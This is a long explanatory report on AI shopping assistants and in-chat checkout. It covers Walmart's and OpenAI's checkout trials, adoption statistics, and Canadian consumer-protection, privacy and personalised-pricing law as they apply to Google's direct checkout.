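By March 2026, Walmart and Gap had taken different positions on who should control checkout in AI services, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). In Canada, a retailer that changes its mind could remove the Buy button from its products and send shoppers back to its own site. This would put few sales at risk while few people buy through Google, but many more if a fifth of the retailer's orders came that way.

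## Do people buy through AI assistants when they can?

So far, most people who shop with AI use it to choose products and then pay somewhere else. The clearest evidence comes from Walmart, which found that shoppers were about a third as likely to buy inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. OpenAI withdrew this form of in-chat checkout in March 2026, about five months after launch. The trial did not involve Google's checkout, which has some advantages that ChatGPT's lacked.

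### Researching, clicking and paying

Suppose three people in Winnipeg ask AI Mode about winter coats. Priya reads the advice and buys a coat at a mall. Marc follows a link to Simons' website and pays there. Helen presses the Buy button and pays with Google Pay.

A survey about using AI to shop would count all three. A count of visits from AI services to online shops would include only Marc, and only Helen has used direct checkout. Most published figures describe people like Priya and Marc, but companies and journalists often present these figures as evidence that people are ready to shop like Helen. Helen never visits the shop's website, so visits from AI services could fall if direct checkout became popular.

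### What the surveys measured

Toneguzzi reports that Google and Angus Reid surveyed 1,057 Canadians in October 2026 and found that 59 per cent of holiday shoppers planned to use an AI tool to help them shop. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the survey is large enough.

The question is too broad. "An AI tool" includes ChatGPT and other assistants as well as Google's, and "help" can mean almost anything. The uses Toneguzzi lists include generating ideas, comparing prices, finding deals and getting help with setting up a product after buying it. Someone who plans to ask a chatbot how to mount a new television could truthfully have said yes. The survey also measured plans, which people don't always carry out, and Google has an interest in showing that AI shopping is popular.

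American surveys from the same season have similar results and the same limits. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). A survey by the company Impact put the share for the whole season at 69% (EMARKETER, 2026, *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI*). The most common planned uses in that survey were finding deals, comparing prices and summarising promotions, which people can do without paying inside an AI service.

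*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions on their behalf. The 23% does not measure how many people would use direct checkout. "Handle transactions on their behalf" suggests software that pays by itself, whereas Google's shoppers see the order and press the button themselves. Some people who distrust software that pays by itself might be happy to use Google's checkout. Others may trust the software but still prefer the shop's website, where they can use their points.

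### Visits from AI services to shops

Adobe publishes some of the most detailed figures on people who click from an AI service to a shop. Its *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that these visits to US retail sites were 91% higher on Cyber Monday than a year earlier. Adobe can draw on more than a trillion visits because it sells analytics software to retailers. It also sells them software for dealing with customers and their AI agents, so it benefits if they think AI traffic is important. Its interpretation therefore calls for caution, but this is not a reason to dismiss the counts.

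Growth is fast but slowing. Adobe also reports that visits rose 1,373% over two years, to 14.73 times their 2024 level. Visits multiplied by 1.91 in the past year, so they must have multiplied by about 7.7 the year before. Some slowing is normal as the numbers get bigger.

Visitors who reach retail sites from AI services are also more likely to buy than those who come from sources such as social media, email and paid search. *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) gives Adobe's results for September, which the table below compares with those for the last two Cyber Mondays. The last row is calculated by dividing revenue per visit by purchases per visit.

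| AI visitors compared with others | Cyber Monday 2025 | September 2026 | Cyber Monday 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time on the site | +36% | +73% | +94% |
| Pages viewed per visit | +2% | +25% | +47% |
| Visits that end in a purchase | +17% | +90% | +72% |
| Revenue per visit | +35% | +83% | +103% |
| Average size of an order | +15% | −4% | +18% |

AI visitors led other visitors in purchases by less on Cyber Monday than in September, possibly because a larger share of all visitors come to buy that day.

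These figures do not show that AI causes people to buy more. GeekRadar's *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who spends half an hour asking a chatbot which monitor will fit a shallow desk. She has made most of the decision by the time she follows a link, so she is more likely to buy than someone who opens a shop's marketing email out of curiosity, whether or not AI is good at recommending monitors.

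Heavy AI users also seem to be bigger spenders to begin with. Shoppers who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average, according to PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026).

The visitors in Adobe's figures also paid on the retailers' own websites, so their high conversion rate is evidence that AI can send retailers good customers, but not that those customers want to pay inside the AI service. A retailer could reasonably take that rate as a reason to keep its own checkout.

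AI assistants still account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain that Wahba cites, based on data from the web-traffic company Similarweb. If shops received a million visits, 10,000 of them from AI services, and 3% of the other visits led to an order, those other visits would produce 29,700 orders. If AI visits converted at a 72% higher rate, they would produce 516 orders, or about 1.7% of the total. By comparison, Adobe attributes 31.5% of online revenue on Cyber Monday to paid search advertising, of which Google is the largest seller.

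It is also unclear whether Adobe's count includes clicks from AI Mode. Adobe describes the sources as "AI-powered chat services and browsers", but AI Mode is part of a search engine. If Adobe treats those clicks as ordinary search traffic, the true number of visits from AI is higher than it reports.

### Why Salesforce's figures are so much larger

Salesforce forecast US$75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales for Cyber Week, the week that includes Black Friday, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). A report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026), describes these more carefully as sales that AI and agents would influence, a broader category than orders placed through AI. It gives a forecast of US$357 billion for total online sales worldwide, so AI would influence about 21% of them.

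Influence is a much looser test than a click or a payment. If a shop's website uses AI to recommend a scarf and a customer buys it, AI has arguably influenced the sale, even if she never opened a chatbot. Priya's coat could have counted too if she had bought it online after asking AI Mode for advice.

After Cyber Week, Salesforce reported that one in five shoppers had started their shopping that week with AI, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026). This figure again measures where shopping starts, not where people pay. Salesforce also found that sales grew 69% faster at brands with their own AI shopping agents than at traditional retailers. If traditional retailers grew by 5%, for example, brands with agents grew by about 8.5%. The agents may have helped, but companies that adopt them early may also be growing faster for other reasons, such as larger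 technology budgets.

Salesforce has a direct interest in this comparison. Its own website, Salesforce's *The #1 Agentic AI CRM* (2026), advertises ready-made AI agents for businesses.

### What happened to Instant Checkout in ChatGPT

OpenAI tried payment inside a conversation before Google. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy a product without leaving ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that the first sellers were on Etsy and that the feature would "soon extend to more than a million Shopify merchants", including the cosmetics brand Glossier and the underwear brand Skims. In November, Walmart added about 200,000 products, according to *Walmart*, Search Engine Land's short report on the results.

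On 3 March 2026, Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors that only around a dozen merchants on its platform were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout the next day, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

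OpenAI said in a blog post, quoted by the news site The Keyword, that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". OpenAI would instead let merchants use their own checkouts and concentrate on helping people find products.

ChatGPT's checkout therefore failed partly because it offered too few products. A shopper who wanted a particular brand of face cream usually couldn't have bought it there, even if she liked the idea. Canadians are in a somewhat similar position with Google, which named only three retailers at launch. If few Canadians use direct checkout this winter, it will be hard to tell whether they dislike paying this way or didn't find a Buy button on the product they wanted.

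### How much Walmart's comparison proves

Walmart's result is more informative because Walmart did offer a wide choice. Daniel Danker, Walmart's executive in charge of product and design, told the magazine WIRED in March 2026 that people were about a third as likely to buy something inside ChatGPT as they were after clicking through to Walmart's website.

Both groups in this comparison started in ChatGPT, which makes it fairer than comparing ChatGPT users with all of Walmart's online customers. But the two groups may have been looking at different products. PPC Land says the comparison was between products sold inside the chatbot and products people had to click out to buy. If the 200,000 products sold inside the chatbot were less attractive or more expensive, they would have sold less well with any checkout.

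The result also depends on who Walmart included in each rate, which is unclear. Suppose 1,000 people see a blender with a buy button in ChatGPT and 10 of them buy it. Another 1,000 see it with a link to Walmart, and 200 follow the link and 6 buy. If Walmart counts only the people who followed the link, the conversion rate is 1% for the button and 3% for the website, even though more people bought the blender through the button.

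Walmart knew which counting method it had used, though, and still switched to putting Sparky, its own shopping assistant, inside ChatGPT so that it would control more of the purchase. This suggests that the trial did disappoint the company, even if the number overstates how much. Danker told Axios that wherever shopping begins, customers should get "the same personalized Walmart experience".

One likely reason for the poor result is that people could buy only one item at a time. Shoppers worried about receiving several parcels, according to Briefly's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped. Here's what comes next*, which summarises PPC Land's article. This would matter especially at Walmart, where someone may want batteries, shampoo and a birthday card in one order.

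The same problem could affect Shoppers Drug Mart in Canada if customers cannot combine products in one order. It matters less to lululemon, since many people buy a single jacket. Direct checkout in Canada might therefore do well for clothes and badly for toiletries.

Other retailers have looked for ways to sell in ChatGPT while keeping more control. Sephora planned a ChatGPT app that would include its loyalty programme and add checkout later, according to Axios. People who use Target's assistant in ChatGPT can describe an occasion, get several suggestions and buy them together, according to Wahba. These arrangements address two of the complaints about early AI checkouts, the missing loyalty points and the separate parcels.

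### Whether Google's checkout is likely to do better

Google starts with some advantages over OpenAI's first attempt, including the cards and addresses that many people have saved in Google Wallet. In the United States, its cart also holds several products, which may ease the worry about separate parcels.

Walmart takes part in that cart, so it still works with Google's AI services. But this doesn't show that its customers like paying on Google's screens, because they can choose to pay on Walmart's site.

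The best evidence for Canada would come from the American service. Google would need to report how many people saw a Buy button, how many pressed it and how many completed the order. The number of buyers who were first-time customers of the retailer would also help.

Comments from American retailers give a rough indication of how much people buy this way. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts in November that agentic shopping still accounted for only a small amount of sales, according to Wahba. Target sells through both Google's checkout and ChatGPT, so Google's service was evidently not yet a major source of its orders. The head of the department store chain Kohl's also called agentic commerce small, but said it drew shoppers who spent more than average.

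Microsoft also lets people pay inside its assistant, Copilot. It launched the feature, Copilot Checkout, on 8 January 2026, according to Rijo. A comparison like Walmart's, on Copilot or in AI Mode, would help show whether people dislike paying in a conversation or whether OpenAI's first attempt was simply poor.

### Agents that pay by themselves

Google still asks shoppers to press a button to buy, but some companies are already trying to remove that step. OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with a service that lets AI agents pay for purchases (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). It is initially available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, through OpenAI's personal assistant agents, called dots. The agent never sees the actual card details, and each purchase requires a security check.

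Unlike Instant Checkout, the new service does not require shops to build a special connection to ChatGPT, because the agent can pay through a website's existing systems. But the purchase will fail if the website blocks the agent or the site's fraud checks reject the transaction.

For now, users approve the purchases. OpenAI expects them to eventually let agents buy within set limits, such as an amount of money, a product category or a time period, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). A parent could then give an agent $60 a month for diapers and let it reorder them.

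Few people bought through AI agents during the 2026 holiday sales. Stripe recorded US$20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times article cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe processed US$40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025. The agents' orders equal about 0.05% of that 2025 total, and their share of 2026 payments was smaller if Stripe's total grew.

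Stripe's figure is fairly credible because the company sells payment services for AI agents and has reason to want a higher number, but it covers only one payment company. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) gives a less precise figure that is also low, with autonomous agents making less than 1% of transactions.

The people Landymore quotes disagree about what the number means. Brian Stempeck, whose company tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing". Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, replied that the technology is three months old and that customers seem to be coming back. Both can be right, because repeat customers are a good sign for any new service but little evidence of whether the other 99% of shoppers will ever try it.

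Shoppers also have practical reasons to be cautious. Visa asked 22 AI agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and each agent made 15 shopping trips. Only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to Wahba. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't ask important questions, such as whether the television had to work well for games.

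Stripe's figure and Visa's test are only weak evidence about Google's service in Canada, because people using it can catch this kind of mistake before they pay. They are more relevant to what Google might offer later. If agents still choose badly four times in ten, removing the payment screen would mainly increase returns.

Some people may not want help with shopping. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director quoted by Landymore, said that shopping is "not really a problem to be solved". This is probably more true of winter coats, which many people enjoy shopping for, than of printer ink, so paying inside an AI service may catch on first for routine purchases.

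### Did only 26 sites adopt UCP?

In September 2026, Rijo published an explanation of UCP under the line "just 26 sites have adopted". That number seems hard to reconcile with Shopify having well over a million merchants.

The 26 is probably a count from a limited sample of websites, or of companies that built their own connections, either of which would leave out most Shopify merchants. It cannot be a count of every shop with a UCP profile, because Shopify hosts profiles for its merchants, and even a tiny fraction of them would far exceed 26.

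Much of the confusion comes from the word "adopted", which can mean that a shop has a UCP profile, that it has a Buy button, or that it receives orders. For example, a candle maker in Moncton who sells through Shopify may already have a profile, but she can't take orders in AI Mode until Google accepts her. Even then, she may not receive an order for months.

Finkelstein's statement in March fits this explanation. Shopify had already built much of the technology, but only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools. Shopify's size shows how many shops might one day use UCP, but it is a very poor guide to how many were using it.

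The number of sites is also a poor measure of how much people can buy. Walmart and Etsy count as two sites, but Walmart is the world's largest retailer and Etsy hosts a great many small sellers. Twenty-six sites of that size would offer shoppers far more than 26 independent shoe shops. For Canadians, the relevant number is how many retailers show a Buy button in Canada, which is smaller and easier to check.

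### Amazon's alternative in Canada

Amazon brought its own AI shopping features to Canada eight days after Google launched direct checkout. They can help fill a cart, buy essentials, summarise and compare products, and track prices, according to MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (12 November 2026).

Selling through an assistant is in some ways easier for Amazon than for Google. Amazon's customers already have an account and a saved address, and they are in a shop when they start talking to the assistant. They can also put dish soap, vitamins and a phone charger in one cart. But Amazon's assistant is built around Amazon's own shop, while AI Mode can suggest a jacket from lululemon next to one from Simons.

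Some of the best reported sales figures are for assistants run by retailers. Amazon's assistant supported US$12 billion in incremental sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's total business, according to a report by the consultancy Kearney that Wahba cites. Incremental sales are those that would not have happened without the assistant, so the figure depends on an estimate of what people would have bought anyway. Walmart has reported that people who use its assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order than its average customer. As with the visitors from AI services, they may have been planning a bigger order already.

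Even if these figures are accurate, they do not show that people want to pay inside a general AI service. An Amazon customer who takes the assistant's advice still pays Amazon. Google is asking people to buy from lululemon or Simons without visiting either shop, which is a bigger change of habit.

### Amazon and other companies' agents

Amazon has blocked other companies' software from reading its site, which makes it harder for AI models to get information about its products and prices. It has also stopped Meta's Muse agent from completing purchases, so customers can't send the agent to buy something they have already chosen.

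Blocked purchases are a particular problem for Meta. According to Landymore, Meta offers Muse for free and hopes to cover its running costs with fees on the purchases Muse makes. If Muse can't buy from Amazon, Meta loses a large share of the orders that could have earned it a fee.

Amazon probably has several motives. A person browsing its site sees sponsored products and suggestions for other things to buy, which an agent sent to buy one phone charger can ignore. Amazon also has its own assistant to promote. It may worry about security too, since a retailer can't easily tell a customer's agent from a criminal's.

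Amazon is willing to work with at least one rival in AI shopping. On 27 February 2026, it announced a partnership with OpenAI that included a US$50 billion investment. Forrester argues the two could dominate Google in this market by combining the most popular AI assistant with the most popular place to search for products. The prediction was bold even at the time, because OpenAI removed Instant Checkout within a week of the announcement. The investment also doesn't by itself give ChatGPT's agents permission to shop on Amazon.

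Google's checkout covers only retailers that agree to take part, and Amazon's seat on the UCP Tech Council does not commit it to doing so. A Canadian who finds a phone charger in AI Mode still has to open Amazon to check whether it costs less there.

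## What protects a Canadian shopper?

Canadian consumer law covers a purchase through direct checkout much as it covers one on the retailer's own website. If something goes wrong, the shopper should usually contact the retailer first, since it is the seller of record, and then her card issuer. Google does not give refunds or settle disputes. She is least protected when Google's AI model describes a product wrongly, because it is unsettled who is responsible for what the model writes.

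| Problem | Contact first | If that fails | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goods never arrive | Retailer | Card issuer | Provincial law on online contracts |
| The AI model described the product wrongly | Retailer | Card issuer in some cases | Provincial law on descriptions, Competition Act |
| The price differs from the retailer's site | Retailer, before paying if possible | Provincial regulator or Competition Bureau | Pricing law, Google's policy |
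| Someone else used the account | Card issuer | The issuer's complaints process | Federal Bank Act |

Most of these rules are provincial. Quebec treats an online contract as made at the consumer's address, so its law protects a buyer in Montreal even when she buys from lululemon, which is based in Vancouver. Ontario's law applies if either the buyer or the seller is in Ontario. Several other provinces have similar rules, based on a model that Canadian governments agreed on in 2001.

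### What the retailer must disclose

Before an online sale in Quebec, the retailer must identify itself and describe the goods in detail, according to the law firm Lavery. It must also give the total price, the delivery date and its cancellation and return policy. Ontario requires similar information for internet purchases over $50. Ontario's disclosure rules therefore don't cover a $35 face cream from Shoppers Drug Mart, but the province's ban on misleading claims still applies.

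In direct checkout, this information reaches the shopper through Google. UCP requires retailers to supply links to their terms and privacy policy, and Google says shoppers must accept the retailer's terms during checkout. But Google's *Shopify Merchant Addendum*, a contract for merchants that use Shopify, makes the display of those terms "subject to any form factor or technical restrictions". On a phone, the return policy may be behind a link. That could be a problem in Quebec, where the retailer must bring the required information expressly to the buyer's attention.

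According to the legal information group Éducaloi, a Quebec buyer can cancel within seven days of receiving her copy of the contract if the information was missing or unclear. Ontario also allows seven days. But neither province gives online shoppers a general right to cancel because they changed their minds. Someone who dislikes the colour of her new sweater depends on the shop's return policy, so she should read it before she pays.

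Quebec, Ontario, British Columbia and New Brunswick have passed reforms to their consumer protection laws, but most of the new requirements were not yet in force when the law firm Osler reviewed them. Ontario's *Consumer Protection Act, 2023* was still marked as not in force in its official text in April 2026. Until it takes effect, Ontario's 2002 law applies.

### The goods never arrive

The shopper should first check whether her order went through. According to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, a purchase can succeed even when the screen shows "Something went wrong". If the order appears under "My orders" in her Google account, it went through. If it doesn't, she should wait for the retailer's confirmation email, because buying again too soon could create a duplicate order. If no email comes, there is no order. Deleting an order from "My orders" does not cancel it.

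If a parcel is late, a Quebec shopper can cancel the order if it has not arrived within 30 days of the promised delivery date, or of the purchase if the shop gave no date, according to the Office de la protection du consommateur, the province's consumer protection regulator. Suppose Sophie, who lives in Montreal, orders a sweater on 10 December 2026 and the shop promises in writing to deliver it by 17 December. She can cancel from 17 January if the sweater still has not arrived.

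She sends the shop a cancellation notice on 18 January, and the shop has 15 days, until 2 February, to refund her. If it doesn't, she has 60 days, until 3 April, to ask her credit card issuer for a chargeback (a reversal of the payment), according to the Office de la protection du consommateur.

Sophie must request the chargeback in writing. The Office de la protection du consommateur lists the required details, including the shop's name, the amount, the reason for cancelling and how she delivered her notice. The confirmation email should supply most of the purchase details, but she needs to keep her own copy of the notice. The issuer has 30 days to acknowledge her request.

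Ontario has similar rules for purchases over $50. The buyer can cancel if the goods are more than 30 days late. The shop then has 15 days to refund her, and if it doesn't, she has a further 60 days to ask her credit card issuer to reverse the charge. If she accepts the late delivery, she loses the right to cancel for lateness. Banks also handle disputes under the card networks' own rules, so a buyer with a smaller order can still ask for her money back. Those rules have their own deadlines, so it helps to call the bank early.

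A shopper's protection depends partly on the type of card. According to the Office de la protection du consommateur, a retailer in Quebec may take payment before delivery only by credit card, and prepaid cards and gift cards do not give a right to a chargeback. Google tells retailers that it does not carry over the card restrictions from their websites, so they have to set them again for direct checkout. A retailer that forgets could accept a card it would refuse on its own site. Google Wallet may contain several kinds of card, so Sophie should check which one Google Pay has selected before she presses the button.

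### The AI model described the product wrongly

Either the retailer or the AI model can introduce mistakes about a product. If a retailer lists a jacket as waterproof in its product data and the jacket leaks, the buyer has a strong case. In Quebec, goods must match the merchant's or manufacturer's statements and advertisements about them. In Ontario, a buyer can cancel a contract within a year if the seller misled them into it.

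A buyer has a harder case if the shop wrote "water-resistant" and the AI model changed it to "waterproof", because the shop can reply that it never made that claim. In Quebec, a merchant is also bound by what its representative says, and a representative can be anyone the merchant has given people good reason to believe is acting for it. A buyer could argue that Google's AI model represents a shop that sells through AI Mode. The shop would answer that the model also recommends its competitors, which a salesperson would be unlikely to do.

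In the best-known Canadian decision on a chatbot's mistake, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate Jake Moffatt, a customer who got wrong information about bereavement fare refunds from the chatbot on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own site, so the decision does not settle whether lululemon is responsible for the output of a model that Google runs. Other courts also do not have to follow the decision.

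The federal Competition Act might apply to Google itself. It prohibits materially misleading claims that promote a product or any business interest, whoever makes them. The Act also protects publishers that pass on someone else's advertisement in good faith, but that defence fits poorly when the publisher's own software wrote the claim. A court might not accept this argument. Even if it did, a case by the Competition Bureau, which enforces the Act, would take years and might not get the buyer her $200 back.

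AI Mode's answers about where a product comes from can go beyond the evidence. Patterson (2026), in *What Google AI Recommends When Shoppers Ask for Canadian-Made Beauty*, reports an audit of AI Mode by the company AIO Mapper. It compared 20 pairs of questions about moisturisers, identical except that one question in each pair asked for a Canadian-made product. The request changed the first recommended brand in all 20 pairs, but only four of the 20 answers to those requests included evidence that any of the top three products was itself made in Canada.

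The other products may still have been made in Canada, since the audit measured only the evidence for it. A Canadian brand can also manufacture abroad. Under the Competition Bureau's guidelines, a product labelled "Made in Canada" should have at least 51% of its direct production costs, and its last substantial step of production, in Canada. A shopper who cares where a product is made can check for the claim on the manufacturer's own page.

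The easiest remedy for a wrong description is an ordinary return, because nobody has to decide who was at fault. If the shop refuses the return, or the item was a final sale, the buyer will need proof of what she read. A screenshot of the AI model's answer is worth taking for an expensive purchase, because the shop may never have seen the conversation and the model may word its answer differently next time.

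### The price differs from the retailer's site

Shoppers can confuse two different problems. The price may rise between the listing and the payment screen, or it may stay the same on Google but be lower on the retailer's website.

Quebec forbids merchants to charge more than the advertised price, and the Competition Act has a similar rule, with exceptions for errors that the seller corrects. If a listing shows a sweater at $128 and the payment screen shows $135 before tax, the shopper can ask the shop to honour the lower price before she pays. If she has already paid, she can ask for the $7 back and complain to her provincial regulator.

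The Competition Act also prohibits drip pricing, in which a seller advertises a price that nobody can pay because the seller adds compulsory fees later. A shop that advertises a $50 cream and then adds a $4 "service fee" to every order breaks this rule. Sales taxes are exempt, so the $144.64 total for Anna's $128.00 sweater is lawful. In 2024 the Competition Tribunal ordered the cinema chain Cineplex to pay almost $39 million over an online booking fee.

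If the website is simply cheaper, the shopper has to rely more on Google's policy, which Google says forbids merchants to show higher prices on Google than on their own sites. That rule is between Google and the retailer, and Canadian law does not generally require a shop to charge the same price everywhere. A shopper who finds the sweater for $120 on the shop's site can report it to Google, but she probably has no right to the $8 difference. It is much easier to check the website before paying.

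### Someone else used the account

If a stranger gets into someone's Google account and buys a $400 coat, the account holder should call her card issuer at once. The federal Bank Act limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use of a bank's credit card to $50, unless she was grossly negligent (or, in Quebec, committed a gross fault). Visa, Mastercard and American Express generally promise she will pay nothing. Debit cards are covered by different rules, including a voluntary code that the banks follow.

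Google's *Pay on an app or website* gives the same advice and explains that Google cannot start a refund or manage a dispute. The account holder still needs to secure her Google account, for example by changing her password and removing unknown devices, because the thief may otherwise make another purchase. She should also contact the shop, which may be able to stop the parcel.

The bank's rules protect a shopper less well when she knows the person who made the purchase. Suppose a teenager buys a coat on his mother's unlocked laptop. The bank may conclude that she let him use the account, especially if she has shared her password. Returning the coat is then simpler than disputing the charge. Google limits shopping in the Gemini app to signed-in adults, but a child can still use a computer where a parent is signed in.

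The shop is more likely than the cardholder to bear the cost of fraud, because Google uses only ordinary card numbers in direct checkout, even if the shop's settings also allow more secure one-time codes. Shops may therefore cancel orders that look suspicious, including some genuine ones.

### What Google's own terms add

Google accepts very little responsibility for these purchases. Under its addendum for Shopify merchants, the merchant handles customer service and any problems with an order, and Google takes no responsibility for payment processing. That contract is between Google and the merchant, so it can't by itself take away a shopper's rights. In its similar policies for users of its payment services, Google says it will not be in a position to arbitrate disputes.

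Google's *Privacy, terms & policies* lists Canada among the countries with their own Google Payments terms. An older Canadian version of the Google Pay terms, from 2024, refers people who pay another company with a saved card to the Google Payments Buyer Terms of Service, though Google may have changed this since. A shopper therefore agrees to at least two sets of terms, the retailer's for the product and Google's for the payment service.

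Neither set of terms can override consumer law. Quebec and Ontario both prevent consumers from signing away their statutory rights, so a clause denying Sophie a refund for a sweater that never arrived would have no effect. It is less certain which of those rights she would have against Google, since most apply to the business that sells the goods.

### Where the shopper's data goes

Google and the retailer keep separate records of a purchase, and the retailer's include the billing address for the buyer's card. If Sophie deletes the order from her Google account, the retailer still has its copy, which it may have to keep for years for tax purposes.

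Shoppers in the Gemini app must also have their history turned on, which lets Google save their conversations. This could matter more to someone asking about a skin condition than about sweaters. Google can also use information from its other services to personalise recommendations for eligible users.

Google's contract addendum limits what Shopify merchants may do with buyers' data. They may use the billing address and card information only for payment, customer support and fraud detection, not to target ads. They may send marketing emails only to buyers who have expressly agreed, for example by ticking a box. This rule is stricter than Canada's anti-spam law. The addendum was not written specifically for Canada, and large retailers such as Loblaw may have agreed to different terms.

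A shopper who links her store account shares more information. Google asks for permission to see her loyalty information and manage her orders, and in return she can get member prices and rewards at participating retailers. The retailer can connect the order to her other purchases there. Someone who only wants one jacket and has no points to spend gains little from linking an account.

The federal privacy law, PIPEDA, requires companies to explain why they collect personal information and to obtain meaningful consent. Companies may use the information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and people can ask to see and correct their records. The federal privacy commissioner can investigate complaints but can't fine a company for an ordinary breach of these rules.

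Quebec's rules are tougher. Law 25, a reform that took effect in stages between 2022 and 2024, requires companies to ask for consent in clear language, separately for each purpose. A company that uses technology to profile people must tell them and leave the profiling off until they turn it on. Companies must also assess the privacy risks before sending personal information outside Quebec, which is likely to happen when a Montrealer buys through Google from a shop in Vancouver. Fines can reach $25 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

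UCP's instructions for linking accounts could be a problem under such rules. In a letter to Google, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that they called for hiding the detailed choice of permissions on the consent screen, and she worried that people would not know what they were sharing. A more innocent explanation is that UCP now combines creating, changing, completing and cancelling a checkout into one permission, because few people would want to approve the four separately. But one button that covered both managing an order and using past purchases for advertising would be much harder to defend in Quebec.

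Canadian regulators have addressed some of these issues in general terms. In December 2023, the federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners published joint principles for generative AI, which call for valid consent, openness and limits on data collection. The principles apply to AI shopping assistants as they do to other chatbots, but they are not a ruling on Google's checkout.

### The dispute over personalised prices

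The argument about personalised prices began on the day Google introduced UCP, when Pichai spoke of "new member" prices and offers based on past purchases. Lindsay Owens, who runs the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy think tank in Washington, warned in posts on 11 and 12 January 2026 that combining search history, conversations with AI and retailers' data could create "the ultimate surveillance pricing squeeze", as quoted by PPC Land.

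Surveillance pricing means using personal data to charge people different prices for the same item. In the worst case, a company works out the most each person would pay and charges exactly that.

Google replied on 13 January that the claims about pricing were inaccurate. It said it strictly prohibits merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites. It said "upselling", a word Owens had picked out, means showing people more expensive products, not charging more for the same one. Google said Direct Offers, its programme for discounts in AI Mode, "cannot be used to raise prices". It also said its Business Agent, which lets shoppers chat with a brand, cannot use data about individuals to change a retailer's prices, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of ‘surveillance pricing’* (2026).

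If Google enforces its rule, it prevents the simplest abuse, a secret surcharge for people who shop through AI, but not personalised pricing in general. Suppose a shop charges everyone $200 for a jacket, then raises the price to $220 everywhere and offers $30 off to shoppers who seem hesitant. Hesitant shoppers now pay $190, while eager ones pay $20 more than before. The shop has still followed Google's rule, because nobody pays more on Google than on the shop's website and every offer is a discount from the current price.

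The rule is also hard to apply if the shop's website shows different prices to different people, because it is unclear which price Google would compare with its own listing. *Your Data, Their Profit* (Owens, 2026), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, gives several examples of such pricing, including a refrigerator on the website of the hardware chain Lowe's that cost $449 in Chicago and $50 more in some other cities.

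Owens also objects that shoppers can't rely on a rule set by a platform "whose paying customers are retailers". This is a fair point about incentives, but Google also has an opposing incentive, because people who regularly found lower prices elsewhere would stop using its checkout.

The testimony's most alarming example is a parent who asks Gemini about a child's fever and has it order a thermometer and medicine. Owens suggests that the assistant could detect the urgency and charge the parent more. This would be difficult in Google's current checkout, because the retailer sets the price and Google's sample messages to the retailer do not include the shopper's reason for buying. A retailer could more easily vary prices by postal code or, if the shopper has linked her account, by her past purchases.

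The testimony shows that companies have used personal data to set prices, but not that anyone has done so through UCP. The concern is mostly about what retailers could do later, as more of them connect and shoppers link more accounts.

Warren sent Google 12 questions on 3 February 2026 and asked for answers within two weeks. One was whether Google or its retail partners would show people personalized prices. Another was whether Google's contracts require retailers to charge the same prices on their own sites. Such a requirement could affect even people who never use AI Mode. If Google one day charged a 5% commission, a shop bound by it would have to absorb the commission or raise prices on its own website too.

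American lawmakers have since moved towards regulation, and Owens counts more than 40 bills in 24 states and cities in 2026. New Jersey has banned the use of personal data to set individual prices for groceries and other household essentials, and New York's legislature has passed a broader ban. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a national ban in Congress. These measures don't protect shoppers in Canada, although a retailer that sells in both countries might prefer to follow one policy.

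The Competition Act has no general ban on charging consumers different prices. It could apply if a shop lied about a discount, for instance by calling $190 a special price when most people paid that. The Competition Bureau published a discussion paper on algorithmic pricing in June 2025 and asked the public for comments, but the paper did not create any new rules.

Privacy law may help more, at least in Quebec. If a company uses only software to make a decision about someone from their personal information, Law 25 requires it to tell them, and to explain the main reasons if they ask. If a retailer's server calculated a price from Sophie's past purchases, that could well count as such a decision. The retailer would then have to tell her about it, but wouldn't necessarily have to offer her the lower price.

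A shopper can roughly test for personalised prices by opening the retailer's website in a private browser window, without signing in, and comparing the price there with the one on Google's payment screen. A lower price on the website is a good reason to buy there. Identical prices do not prove that everyone pays the same, since both could depend on her location.

### Security risks when AI agents pay

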